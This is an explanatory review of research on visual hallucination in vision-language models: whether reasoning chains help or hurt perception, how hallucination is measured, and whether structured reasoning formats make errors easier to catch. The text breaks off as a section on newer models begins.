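# Visual hallucination in long multimodal reasoning, and whether structured reasoning formats reduce it

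## How vision-language models reason about images, and what counts as a hallucination

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. The models also make false statements about images, such as naming an object that is not there, and researchers call this visual hallucination. Since late 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The extra text helps with mathematics and other multi-step problems, but *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and studies by several other groups report more visual hallucination along with it. One proposed remedy is to require a set format for the reasoning, such as labelled stages or coordinates that tie each statement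 to a place in the image.

Whether reasoning increases hallucination, and whether a structured format reduces it, depends partly on how hallucination is measured. A model can write a longer text, make more claims about the image, or get a higher share of its claims wrong. These changes often occur together, but common measures do not all track the same one.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and computes with these vectors. Images must also be turned into vectors. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a vision encoder turns small square patches of the image into vectors, a merger compresses each two-by-two block of these into one visual token, and a large language model processes the visual tokens along with the text (Qwen, 2025). *A failure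 of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, visual tokens go into the context, the whole sequence of tokens from which the model computes the next one, "like the embedding of any other token".

The area of an image that one token covers varies between systems. In the Qwen3.8 encoder examined in *ResVision* (2026), each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. OpenAI's recent models use patches of the same size, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image becomes 1,024 patches. Claude models use 28 by 28 pixel squares, and recent ones shrink any image that would need more than 4,784 tokens, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Vision*. Google's Gemma 3 uses far fewer tokens, pooling 4,096 patches into 256, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports. Some visual errors begin at this stage, before the model writes anything, because fine detail can be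 lost and reasoning over the same tokens cannot recover it. For example, *ResVision* reports that counting gets worse once there are more objects than tokens.

### Writing one token at a time

The model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end of the context and repeats the process. Each prediction uses attention, which gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Tokens with higher weights contribute more to the prediction. Visual attention is the share of the weight that falls on the image tokens.

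Longer reasoning might reduce the share of attention a model gives to the image. Suppose an image takes 1,000 tokens and the question takes 50. If the model spread its attention evenly, the image would get 95% of it at first and 49% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Real attention is far from even, so these figures are not predictions, but a longer text does divide the same total among more tokens.

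A direct answer follows the question at once. A reasoning chain is text that the model writes to work towards an answer before giving it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, write the two steps as probabilities, where *v* is the image, *x* the question, *z* the chain and *y* the answer:

$$p(z_t \mid v, x, z_{<t}) \qquad \text{and then} \qquad p(y_t \mid v, x, z, y_{<t})$$

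Each token of the chain, and then the answer, depends on the image, the question and all the chain tokens before it. The image therefore remains available throughout, but the model's own sentences are also input, and nothing in the context distinguishes a sentence the model based on the image from one it guessed. If an early sentence says a ball is in the air, the model can base later sentences on that one instead of on the image.

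*From Perception to Reasoning*, a survey by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), gives a simpler formula in which the answer depends only on the last reasoning step. Taken literally, this would mean that the image can affect the answer only through the reasoning chain. The models described above can also use the image directly when they answer, and how much they do so has to be measured by experiment.

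Many models will write a reasoning chain if the prompt asks for one. A reasoning model has been trained further to write one by default, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Its base model is the model that this training started from. Some developers release both kinds of model. Qwen3-VL, for example, comes in "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants. A chain is free-form unless a structured format prescribes its layout.

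### Two kinds of long context

"Long context" has two meanings in this literature. In the first, the image and the question stay the same while the model's own text grows. That text need not be very long. The nine reasoning models that Liu and colleagues compared wrote on average about 90 to 190 tokens on perception questions and about 260 to 470 on reasoning questions, fewer than many systems use to represent one large photograph.

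In the second, the input is long because it contains many images, a video, or a conversation. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) uses a modest eight video frames at 256 tokens each, while *Script* (2025) turns 64 frames into 10,816 visual tokens. Commercial systems accept far more images in one request, up to 600 for Claude and 1,500 for OpenAI's models.

Long videos and long reasoning chains strain a model in different ways. Extra frames add evidence and may raise the images' share of the context, but the model has to find the frame that matters. Extra reasoning comes from the model itself and adds no new evidence. A finding about one is therefore weak evidence about the other. Conversations combine the two because, as Anthropic notes, each request resends the history, so the model's earlier answers return as input along with the earlier images.

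### What counts as a visual hallucination

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination broadly, as a response that does not match the visual content. A narrower definition helps when counting hallucinations. A visual claim is a statement about what an image shows, and a visual hallucination is a visual claim that the image contradicts or does not support. Omissions are not hallucinations under this definition. The paper also mentions leaving out objects as a failure, but most research excludes omissions, partly because human judges mind them less than errors. As a result, a model can score well by writing very little.

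Imagine a photograph of a baseball game. A batter in a red shirt has his bat raised, a catcher crouches behind him, and an umpire stands behind the catcher. There is no ball in the frame. Four kinds of false claim are possible:

- **Object:** there is a ball in front of the plate.
- **Attribute:** the batter's shirt is blue.
- **Relation:** the umpire stands between the batter and the catcher.
- **Count:** there are four people.

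Researchers disagree on how to classify counting errors. Bai and colleagues treat them as attribute errors, as does *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), whereas *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) groups them with object errors. The "attribute" error rates in two papers may therefore cover different mistakes.

The ball is the most instructive of the four, because nothing in the picture suggests it except that baseball scenes usually have one. An expectation like this, which comes from text alone, is called a language prior. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a captioning model that added a nonexistent fork to a plate of food, writing "with broccoli and a fork". A classifier given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a language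 model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found a related pattern in four later models. Roughly half of the objects they invented were among the ten most frequent in MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs that much of their training data drew on.

A reasoning error is a mistake in inference rather than perception. Suppose a model writes that a picture shows three people, that two of them wear helmets, and that two are therefore bareheaded. If both observations are correct, the error is in the subtraction. In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between errors in extracting information from the image and faulty inference from information already extracted. But they call both "hallucination", as do Dong, Ni and colleagues (2025) in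 *MIRAGE*.

Perception errors and reasoning errors are hard to separate in practice. To isolate reasoning errors, Dong and colleagues kept only the 1,329 questions for which three models described the image accurately but often reasoned badly. However, an accurate description can still omit the detail needed to answer the question. They also count misread spatial relations as reasoning hallucinations, although a false statement about where an umpire stands is also a false claim about the image.

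Error shares also need careful interpretation. *ThinkWise* (2026), which presents a method for training models when to reason at length, sorts 200 wrong answers from each model by cause. In the model trained with this method, the share of perception errors was 8.4 percentage points lower and the share of calculation errors was 8.5 points higher. Because the number of errors examined was fixed, a fall in one share had to raise another, so the higher share of calculation errors does not show that the trained model calculates worse.

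### How researchers measure it

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for image captions. It compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects really present, and it has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

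In one example, a model captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph shows no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is false, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33, and the only sentence contains a false object, so CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1.00. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object and ignores colours, positions and numbers.

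Caption length affects the two versions of CHAIR differently. If every object mention had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption with three mentions would contain an error 14% of the time and one with twelve mentions 46% of the time, while CHAIR<sub>i</sub> would stay at 5%. Li and colleagues, who applied CHAIR<sub>s</sub> to whole captions, found that MiniGPT-4's captions became almost five times as long when they changed the prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image". The share of captions with a false object (CHAIR<sub>s</sub>) rose from 9.5% to 31.5%, while the share of mentioned objects that were false (CHAIR<sub>i</sub>) rose only from 6.7% to 9.2%. Most of the increase in CHAIR<sub>s</sub> probably came from saying more, but not all of it, since CHAIR<sub>i</sub> also rose.

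Li and colleagues responded with POPE, which replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. The last group tests language priors most directly. The even split also exposes models that agree with everything. When the absent objects were chosen at random, LLaVA, an early open model, answered yes 95% of the time and was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. POPE covers only objects. *AMBER* (2023) extends the method to attributes and relations, and most 2023 models did worst on relations.

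*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,129 yes/no questions on 346 images. People edited more than half of the images by hand, in ways that could change the right answer. Besides accuracy, the benchmark reports how often a model gets every question about one image right, and how often it gets one question right on every version of the image. The last score is the strictest, because a model that always answers yes fails whenever an edit flips the answer. GPT-4V scored 31% on this measure, and the 14 other systems tested scored below 16%. A low score can have causes other than hallucination, because the test also includes optical illusions, mathematics and questions that a model could answer from memory, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas.

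Researchers usually have another model judge open-ended answers. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer to a perception question with a reference answer, score it from 0 to 6, and count any score below 3 as a hallucination. Their RH-AUC metric combines scores at several chain lengths. A scoring threshold classifies even a partly wrong answer as either a hallucination or not, and the result depends on the judge model.

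POPE, HallusionBench and this kind of judging score only the final answer, so a chain can contain false claims and still pass if its answer is correct. CHAIR works on any text, and Fang and colleagues used it to score the chain and the answer separately. Other groups have built judges for the chain itself. Dong and colleagues extract its steps and claims and match them with a reference chain, which can penalise a true observation that the reference lacks. Jin and colleagues trained models to mark the false passages in a response. Their best average F1 score, which accounts for both missed passages and false alarms, was 64 out of 100, so automatic counts of false claims inside a chain are still rough.

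### One picture, four answers

For the baseball photograph, the right answer to "Is there a ball in the picture?" is no. The invented answers below make the same mistake in four different forms. In the last, each box gives the left, top, right and bottom edges of a region in pixels, measured from the top left corner of the image, as in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*.

| Form | Text | Visual claims | False claims |
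|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Yes. | 1 | 1 |
| Free-form chain | The batter has his bat raised and the catcher crouches behind him. A raised bat means a pitch, so the ball must be just in front of the plate. Yes. | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled stages | TASK: check for a ball. DESCRIPTION: a batter with his bat raised, a catcher crouching behind him, an umpire behind the catcher, a ball in front of the plate. REASONING: the description includes a ball. ANSWER: yes. | 4 | 1 |
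| Coordinates | Batter [300, 180, 460, 640]; catcher [520, 400, 660, 650]; umpire [640, 250, 780, 640]; ball [228, 372, 246, 390]. The list includes a ball. Yes. | 4 | 1 |

All four answers would get the same POPE score and the same false-claim count of one. But the share of claims that are false falls from 100% to 25%, only because the longer answers add unrequested true statements.

The layout does change where the mistake appears and how easily someone could catch it. In the free-form chain, the ball first appears in the middle of an inference, and a reader has to work out that "must be" is a guess. The labelled version puts it in the description, which a person or a second model could compare with the photograph before any reasoning starts. With coordinates, the checker only has to crop an 18-pixel square and see whether it contains a ball. The crop must use the right scale, since Claude's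 coordinates refer to the image after resizing, according to Anthropic. Even with coordinates, a model can still draw a box around empty grass and label it a ball.

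## Comparisons of models answering with and without a reasoning chain

Researchers usually test the effect of reasoning on vision by comparing a reasoning model with its base model, or by prompting a single model both with and without a request for a reasoning chain. In these tests, chains tend to help with mathematics, science and questions about several images, but hurt with counting, locating objects and reading medical images. Results on spatial questions conflict, and the strongest models of late 2026 show almost no loss from using a chain.

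Comparing a reasoning model with its base model does not isolate the effect of the reasoning chain, because the models differ in training as well as in how much they write. Comparing two prompts on the same model keeps the training the same, but the format of the answer often changes along with the reasoning. Most of the studies also measure accuracy, which can fall for reasons other than visual hallucination.

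### Reasoning models and their base models

Liu and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with their Qwen2.5-VL base models, which had 3 billion or 7 billion parameters. Every reasoning model did worse overall than its base model across five visual perception benchmarks. The researchers interpret this as increased hallucination, but three of the benchmarks (MMVP, MMEvalPro and VMCBench) are multiple-choice tests, whose scores don't distinguish hallucination from other causes of wrong answers.

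The training method also seems to matter. Some developers use only reinforcement learning, while others first use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and then reinforcement learning. On four perception benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found that the base models were the most accurate, followed by the models trained only with reinforcement learning, and then the models trained with both methods. They suggest that models learn rigid reasoning paths from imitation and so write redundant steps about simple pictures.

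Liu and colleagues' own benchmark shows a similar pattern for 7-billion-parameter models. Four models trained with only reinforcement learning answered 60% to 63% of perception questions correctly, while two that also had supervised fine-tuning scored 56% and 59%. The pattern did not hold among the three smaller models, where the one trained with both methods came second. The two larger models trained with both methods also produced longer chains, averaging 163 and 188 tokens against 90 to 140 for the other four. The amount of training data differed widely too, with 6,000 examples for MM-R1 and 157,000 for R1-OneVision. Since they did not retrain any model under controlled conditions, the ranking could reflect chain length or data as much as training method.

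*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) separated these factors a little further by testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B and eight reasoning models built on it, each with and without a reasoning chain. The tests covered 13 multiple-choice benchmarks on spatial questions, such as where one object lies relative to another. Random guessing would score 39% on average.

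| Model | Accuracy with a chain (%) | Accuracy of direct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| ThinkLite | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| GThinker | 62.5 | 39.4 |
| TreeVGR | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| ViGoRL | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.9 | 59.6 |
| R1-OneVision | 46.9 | 47.8 |

Seven of the eight reasoning models scored lower with a chain than the base model did when answering directly. This is the paper's main result, although ThinkLite and GThinker fell short by less than 0.2 points. Six of the eight beat the base model when it also wrote a chain. For most of these models, the extra training seems to have recovered some of the accuracy that the base model loses when it reasons, but not enough to match its direct answers.

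Direct answers help show whether a model's losses come from its training or its reasoning chain. Without a chain, five of the reasoning models scored within about half a point of the base model, so training probably did little damage to their spatial perception. R1-OneVision scored about 13 points below the base model with a chain and about 15 points below it without one. Unless it kept reasoning when told not to, most of its loss must come from training. GThinker's direct score is a poor measure of its vision, because it kept producing malformed chains when prompted for a plain answer. In one case it wrote line breaks until the output ended.

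Results are milder across a wider range of tasks. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 non-reasoning models and 8 reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, and compared six of the reasoning models with their base models. The average scores of the five open reasoning models differed from those of their base models by −2.3 to +1.6 points. VL-Rethinker-7B gained 0.6 points, although it had lost 1.7 in the spatial study, so a model's measured gain or loss can depend on the mix of tasks. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking gained 6.3 points on average and 24.7 in algorithmic reasoning. Jin, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the open models gained little because their developers trained them mainly on mathematics.

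### One model under two prompts

Jin, Zhu and colleagues removed the difference in training by giving the same non-reasoning models two prompts, one asking them to think before answering and the other asking them to answer directly. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, when the models wrote a reasoning chain.

| Perception task | Change | Reasoning task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
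| General visual questions | +0.5 | Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Reading text in images | +0.8 | Science | +2.9 |
| Locating objects | −4.6 | Logic | +1.9 |
| Hallucination tests | +1.1 | Algorithms | +0.2 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge | −3.3 | Spatial reasoning | +0.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 | Several images | +4.9 |

The gains in mathematics and science make sense because these problems mostly require text reasoning once the model has read the diagram. When given several images, models tended to describe each one and then reason from the descriptions. On logic and algorithms, chains often helped larger models and hurt smaller ones. Results on hallucination tests, which matter most here, improved slightly on average across many models, though some models may have done worse.

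Even in mathematics, reading the image is harder for models than reasoning in text. Jin, Zhu and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into visual steps, such as recognising that two triangles are similar, and textual steps, such as solving the equation that follows. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual steps. Across models, accuracy on whole mathematics problems also correlated more strongly with accuracy on the visual steps (0.84) than on the textual ones (0.70). A reasoning chain gives the model room to work through the textual steps, but it does not improve the model's reading of the image.

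The small gain on spatial reasoning conflicts with Kancheti and colleagues, who report that chain prompts lowered spatial accuracy by about 3% on average across several model families. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with a chain on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Its largest fall was from 83.8% to 76.1% on the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench, while its score on 3DSRBench rose from 55.4% to 57.1%. The two studies used different sets of models, and the wording of the prompt can also change the result. GThinker scored 62.5% with the chain prompt its developers had used in training and 59.6% with a generic one, a gap about as large as the average loss from reasoning.

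The choice of questions can affect the measured effect of a reasoning chain just as much. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (November 2026) tested eight open models on 2,850 spatial questions with two possible answers. Short chains significantly lowered accuracy in six of them, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. But 500 of the questions showed drawn shapes in which the front shape was always larger, so a model could do well on them from size alone. Without those questions, three models lost accuracy and one gained. On a separate set of 767 questions about natural images, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the seven models tested.

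Zhang attributes much of this variation to the accuracy of what the models write. Once a model has written which object is closer, its answer usually matches that statement. A chain therefore helps when the written statements are more accurate than the model's direct answers, and hurts when they are less accurate. On depth questions from CV-Bench, Phi-3.5-Vision answered 76% correctly without a chain and 53% with one, and only 54% of its written statements about depth were right. For InternVL3-8B, all three figures were about 86%, so the chain made no difference.

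Writing a reasoning chain can also make a model rely less on a misleading visual cue. Zhang built a set of 1,600 questions about overlapping shapes in which neither size nor height in the picture reveals which shape is in front. When answering directly, two reasoning models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, chose the lower shape as the closer one about three-quarters of the time. They relied less on height when they wrote a chain, and their accuracy rose by 5.7 and 8.2 points. These gains are evidence against the idea that reasoning always weakens perception.

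Medical images give the most one-sided result. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on five medical image benchmarks. Reasoning chains lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and raised it by less than 0.1 points in the other. The average loss ranged from 1.4 points for Grok-4-Fast to 14.3 for Hulu-Med, a medical model. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 67.0%.

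Wu and colleagues blame perception. Signs of disease can be subtle, and a model that describes them badly will then reason from its own bad description. To test this, they gave four models a box marking the relevant part of each image and a description written by an expert-level model. On SLAKE, the benchmark used for this test, the gap between the two prompts almost vanished for three of the four:

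| Model | Direct, no help (%) | Chain, no help (%) | Direct, with box and description (%) | Chain, with box and description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0 | 68.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4 | 63.2 | 88.5 | 77.9 |

This fits the perception account but does not prove it. A good description may contain the answer, which would make the two prompts' scores similar whatever caused the original gap. Hulu-Med still scored more than 10 points lower with a chain, so something else probably affects it. The prompts also requested different answer formats. The direct prompt asked for "a single word or phrase", while the reasoning prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer with no length limit. This could affect the scores because some of the benchmark questions are open-ended.

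The same study found that chains helped Qwen3-VL on general benchmarks, including CV-Bench and BLINK. In Zhang's tests, however, a chain lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on depth questions, from 95.2% to 92.3% on CV-Bench and from 87.9% to 83.1% on BLINK. Zhang used only parts of these benchmarks and limited chains to 512 tokens, while Wu and colleagues allowed up to 8,192. Whether a chain helps may therefore depend on the choice of questions and the token limit, even for the same model and benchmark.

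### Proprietary models and hidden reasoning

Prompting for a reasoning chain made little difference to the scores of OpenAI's models in the spatial study by Kancheti and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 0.7 points lower, GPT-5-mini 0.1 points higher and GPT-5-nano 1.2 points lower. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini each gained half a point or less.

Kancheti and colleagues think that shorter reasoning may explain the difference from open models. GPT-5-mini's chains were about 350 characters long, compared with about 3,600 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The proprietary models' chains also lacked the repeated loops and phrases such as "let me reconsider" that were common in the open ones. But Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost only 0.6 points from reasoning, despite its long chains. The models also differ in training and probably in size, so comparing them cannot show that shorter chains preserve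 accuracy. Varying the length of one model's chains would test this better.

Another problem with the GPT-5 figures is that these models can reason in text that OpenAI does not show to users. A prompt for a direct answer may therefore remove the visible chain without stopping the reasoning, and the 350 characters may be only part of what the model wrote.

Zhang measured this problem in six proprietary models from late 2026. The test had 576 questions about which of two overlapping shapes was in front, made harder with blur, low contrast and very thin overlaps. The last column below shows how often each model's visible chain contained a false statement about the shapes on questions the model had answered correctly without one.

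| Model | Direct answer (%) | Visible chain (%) | False statement in the chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 96.7 | 96.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 91.3 | 93.2 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4 | 78.8 | 7.9 |
| HY4 | 69.2 | 70.9 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0 | 59.4 | 19.1 |

No model became significantly worse at telling the two arrangements apart when it wrote a visible chain, and GPT-6-Astra became better. However, depending on the model and question set, 52% to 100% of the calls for "direct" answers produced hidden reasoning tokens. The table therefore shows the effect of adding a visible chain to a model that has often already reasoned.

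Zhang could switch hidden reasoning off completely in only two of the models, and reasoning had opposite effects on their scores. The scores are given as *d′*, which measures how well a model tells two cases apart, with 0 meaning it is guessing. Turning hidden reasoning on lowered Qwen3.8-Max's score from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 0.38 to 0.56. These results come from one narrow task, but they suggest that reasoning no longer typically lowers the strongest models' scores, at least on questions like these.

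### When a wrong answer is a hallucination

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that reasoning chains reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons, covering 11 models and seven tasks. The tasks come from Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical questions and references, and none requires an image. They include recognising nonsensical questions and recalling an article's title from its database number. The result is good evidence that reasoning can help a model recall or check medical facts, but it does not show whether the model reads a scan correctly. The scoring gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a quarter of a point for a wrong one, so "hallucination" here largely means a wrong answer.

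The evidence is mixed even for medical text. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 68.7% for models with explicit reasoning and 64.7% for models without it. The reasoning group included o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Because the two groups contained different models, differences other than reasoning could explain the 4-point gap.

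Fang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Slower Isn't Truer*, looked at invented visual details, which are a more direct sign of visual hallucination than a drop in multiple-choice accuracy. They built 5,000 prompts of increasing complexity around incomplete or misleading images, with annotations by 50 people. Reasoning models were more likely than faster chat models to invent plausible details in support of a false conclusion. The paper compares this to a depth-first search that keeps following one flawed premise, while the chat models considered more possibilities and were more cautious. Because the images were chosen to induce errors, the finding may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Comparing reasoning models with chat models also, again, doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning chain from that of training.

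To connect lost accuracy with false visual claims, Zhang had two AI models read the chains from the 3,014 cases in which seven open models answered a question about overlapping shapes correctly without a chain and wrongly with one. In 57% of these cases, the last statement about the shapes before the conclusion was false, which makes it a visual hallucination. In another 24%, that statement was true but the answer was still wrong, usually when the question reversed the wording. For example, the question was "Is K behind F?" and the model wrote that F was in front of K. The remaining 20% contained no explicit statement about which shape was in front (percentages total 101 because of rounding).

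The share of such losses due to false statements varied widely between models. It was 96% in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 23% in Molmo-7B-D, which more often described the shapes correctly and then answered wrongly. Models can therefore lose similar amounts of accuracy while hallucinating at very different rates. Chains also corrected 2,502 wrong direct answers, so the net loss was much smaller than 3,014. The audit checked only the statement that led to each answer, so it cannot show whether the overall share of false visual claims rose as the models wrote more.

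## Experiments that vary the length or content of the context

As with the two versions of CHAIR, a longer text can contain more errors even if each statement in it is just as reliable. Suppose a model gets 2% of its visual claims wrong, and one error does not make another more likely. A text with *n* claims then contains at least one error with probability

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is 9.6% for 5 claims and 63.6% for 50. Only a rise in the share of false claims would show that a model's statements become less reliable as it writes more.

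Models can rank differently by the share of their texts that contain an error than by the share of their claims that are false. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) had several models describe images from AMBER. Of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned, 11.2% were absent from the image, compared with 6.6% for the newer Qwen2-VL. But 50.3% of Qwen2-VL's descriptions contained a hallucination, slightly more than LLaVA-1.5's 47.9%, probably because Qwen2-VL's descriptions contain more claims. They covered 71.8% of the annotated objects, compared with 50.2% for LLaVA-1.5's.

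Correlations between length and hallucination are therefore hard to interpret. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, answers with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters and answers without one averaged 402. Gemini 3 Flash had a similar gap, with averages of 1,406 and 427. A randomly chosen answer with a hallucination is longer than a randomly chosen answer without one 78% of the time. A constant error rate per claim could produce this pattern, and so could the mix of questions, since open-ended questions tend to get long answers. On narrow questions, where all the answers were short, length predicted hallucination no better than chance.

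Difficulty is another problem, because a model may write more when a question is hard. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that wrong answers on reasoning benchmarks usually had longer reasoning chains, which it attributes to harder problems. It found no clear relation between length and accuracy on perception benchmarks. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to vary it while keeping the question the same.

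### Setting the length of the chain

Liu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning chain in five reasoning models on six benchmarks, using three methods. The simplest is a token budget, which caps the number of tokens in the chain. In the second, the researchers halt a chain partway, under a limit of 4,096 tokens, and append the word "Wait" to make the model continue reasoning.

The third method, steering, changes the model's internal state. At each layer of the network, the model represents every token as a vector called a hidden state. Liu and colleagues sorted a model's chains into long and short ones, averaged the hidden states in each group, and took the difference. While the model writes a new chain, they add a multiple of this difference at every layer ℓ:

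$$d^{\ell} = S^{\ell}_{\text{long}} - S^{\ell}_{\text{short}}, \qquad S^{\ell}_{\text{steered}} = S^{\ell} + \alpha\, d^{\ell}$$

The number α runs from −0.15 to 0.15, and higher values give longer chains.

With all three methods, accuracy tended to rise with length and then fall. The best length depended on the task. Longer chains worked better on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, while scores on MMHal, a hallucination benchmark with open-ended questions, peaked at short or moderate lengths. The chains in these tests were fairly short, up to about 600 tokens for reasoning and 300 for perception.

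Liu and colleagues also tested an empty chain, which keeps the layout of a reasoning chain but has no content. Accuracy on both kinds of task fell below its level at normal lengths. If every token of reasoning harmed perception, the empty chain should have given the best perception scores. Accuracy may have fallen because these models have learned to answer only after reasoning, which makes an empty chain unfamiliar to them. An answer given after an empty chain is not equivalent to a direct answer from the base model.

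Steering may change more than length. If models write long chains mainly about hard questions, the difference between the two averages may capture difficulty or hesitation as well as length. Pushing hidden states away from their usual values could also damage the output regardless of length. The other two methods show a similar trend, so these effects are less likely to explain the whole result.

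Interrupting a model partway through its reasoning chain avoids the problem. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) stopped three reasoning models at commas, full stops or line breaks, told them time was up, and asked for an answer. Accuracy again rose early in the chain and then levelled off or fell. On HallusionBench and MMStar, which rely heavily on perception, final accuracy was more than 2% below its peak, which cancelled most of the gain from reasoning.

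In one example, a model was asked how many white cats were in a photograph, and the correct answer was four. When stopped after describing two cats, it answered four. When it finished its reasoning chain, it described a fifth cat and answered five. The correct early answer cannot have come from those two descriptions alone, so the model must have used the image directly or guessed.

Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1. Perception errors made up 55% of them and logical errors 33%. Stopping the reasoning earlier would have produced the right answer for about 59% of the perception errors and 25% of the logical ones. These figures are generous because they include any error for which at least one earlier stop gives the right answer. Someone who guessed at random at each of five stops on a four-option question would be right at least once 76% of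 the time. A model's successive answers are much less independent than those guesses, but some recoveries are probably luck. The figures also leave out cases where stopping earlier would have replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one.

### One score for reasoning and perception

Because reasoning and perception can peak at different lengths, a comparison at one length can mislead. Liu and colleagues proposed RH-AUC to summarise performance across lengths. At each length they record a model's reasoning accuracy *R* and its perception accuracy *H*, where a higher *H* means less hallucination. They rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1, sort the pairs by *R*, and compute the area under the resulting curve:

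$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} (R_{i+1} - R_i)\,\frac{H_i + H_{i+1}}{2}$$

Here is an invented example with three lengths, rescaled using the model's own lowest and highest scores:

| Chain | Reasoning (%) | Perception (%) | Rescaled *R* | Rescaled *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 62 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Long | 54 | 50 | 1 | 0 |

The area from short to medium is 0.71 × 0.92, or about 0.65, and from medium to long it is 0.29 × 0.42, or about 0.12. The RH-AUC is therefore about 0.77.

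Liu and colleagues rescale the scores to make models comparable, but they do not say whether the lowest and highest values come from each model separately or from all models together. Their results fit separate rescaling better. If all models shared the same limits, a model whose reasoning accuracy hardly changed with length would have a very narrow curve and a score near zero, but no published score is below 0.46.

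If each model's scores are rescaled separately, the area doesn't show how much perception the model loses. A model with perception scores of 62, 61.8 and 60.8 would also get 0.77 in the example, although it loses only 1.2 points and the first model loses 12. The area can also fail to show the direction of the effect, because it is 0.5 whether perception falls steadily from its maximum to its minimum as reasoning improves or rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum.

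RH-Bench, the benchmark that goes with this metric, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions from existing datasets. Nine models had RH-AUC scores between 0.46 and 0.63. Ocean-R1-7B scored highest and also wrote the shortest reasoning chains. The ranking is harder to defend lower down, where ThinkLite-VL-7B scored 0.52 and the smaller Ocean-R1-3B scored 0.53, even though ThinkLite-VL-7B answered more perception questions (63.3% against 52.8%) and more reasoning questions (50.4% against 45.6%) correctly. The separate accuracies are more useful for choosing between these two models.

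### Longer chains in newer models

All the models in Liu and colleagues' study were built on Qwen2.5-VL. Results from newer models vary more, and several show gains from longer reasoning.

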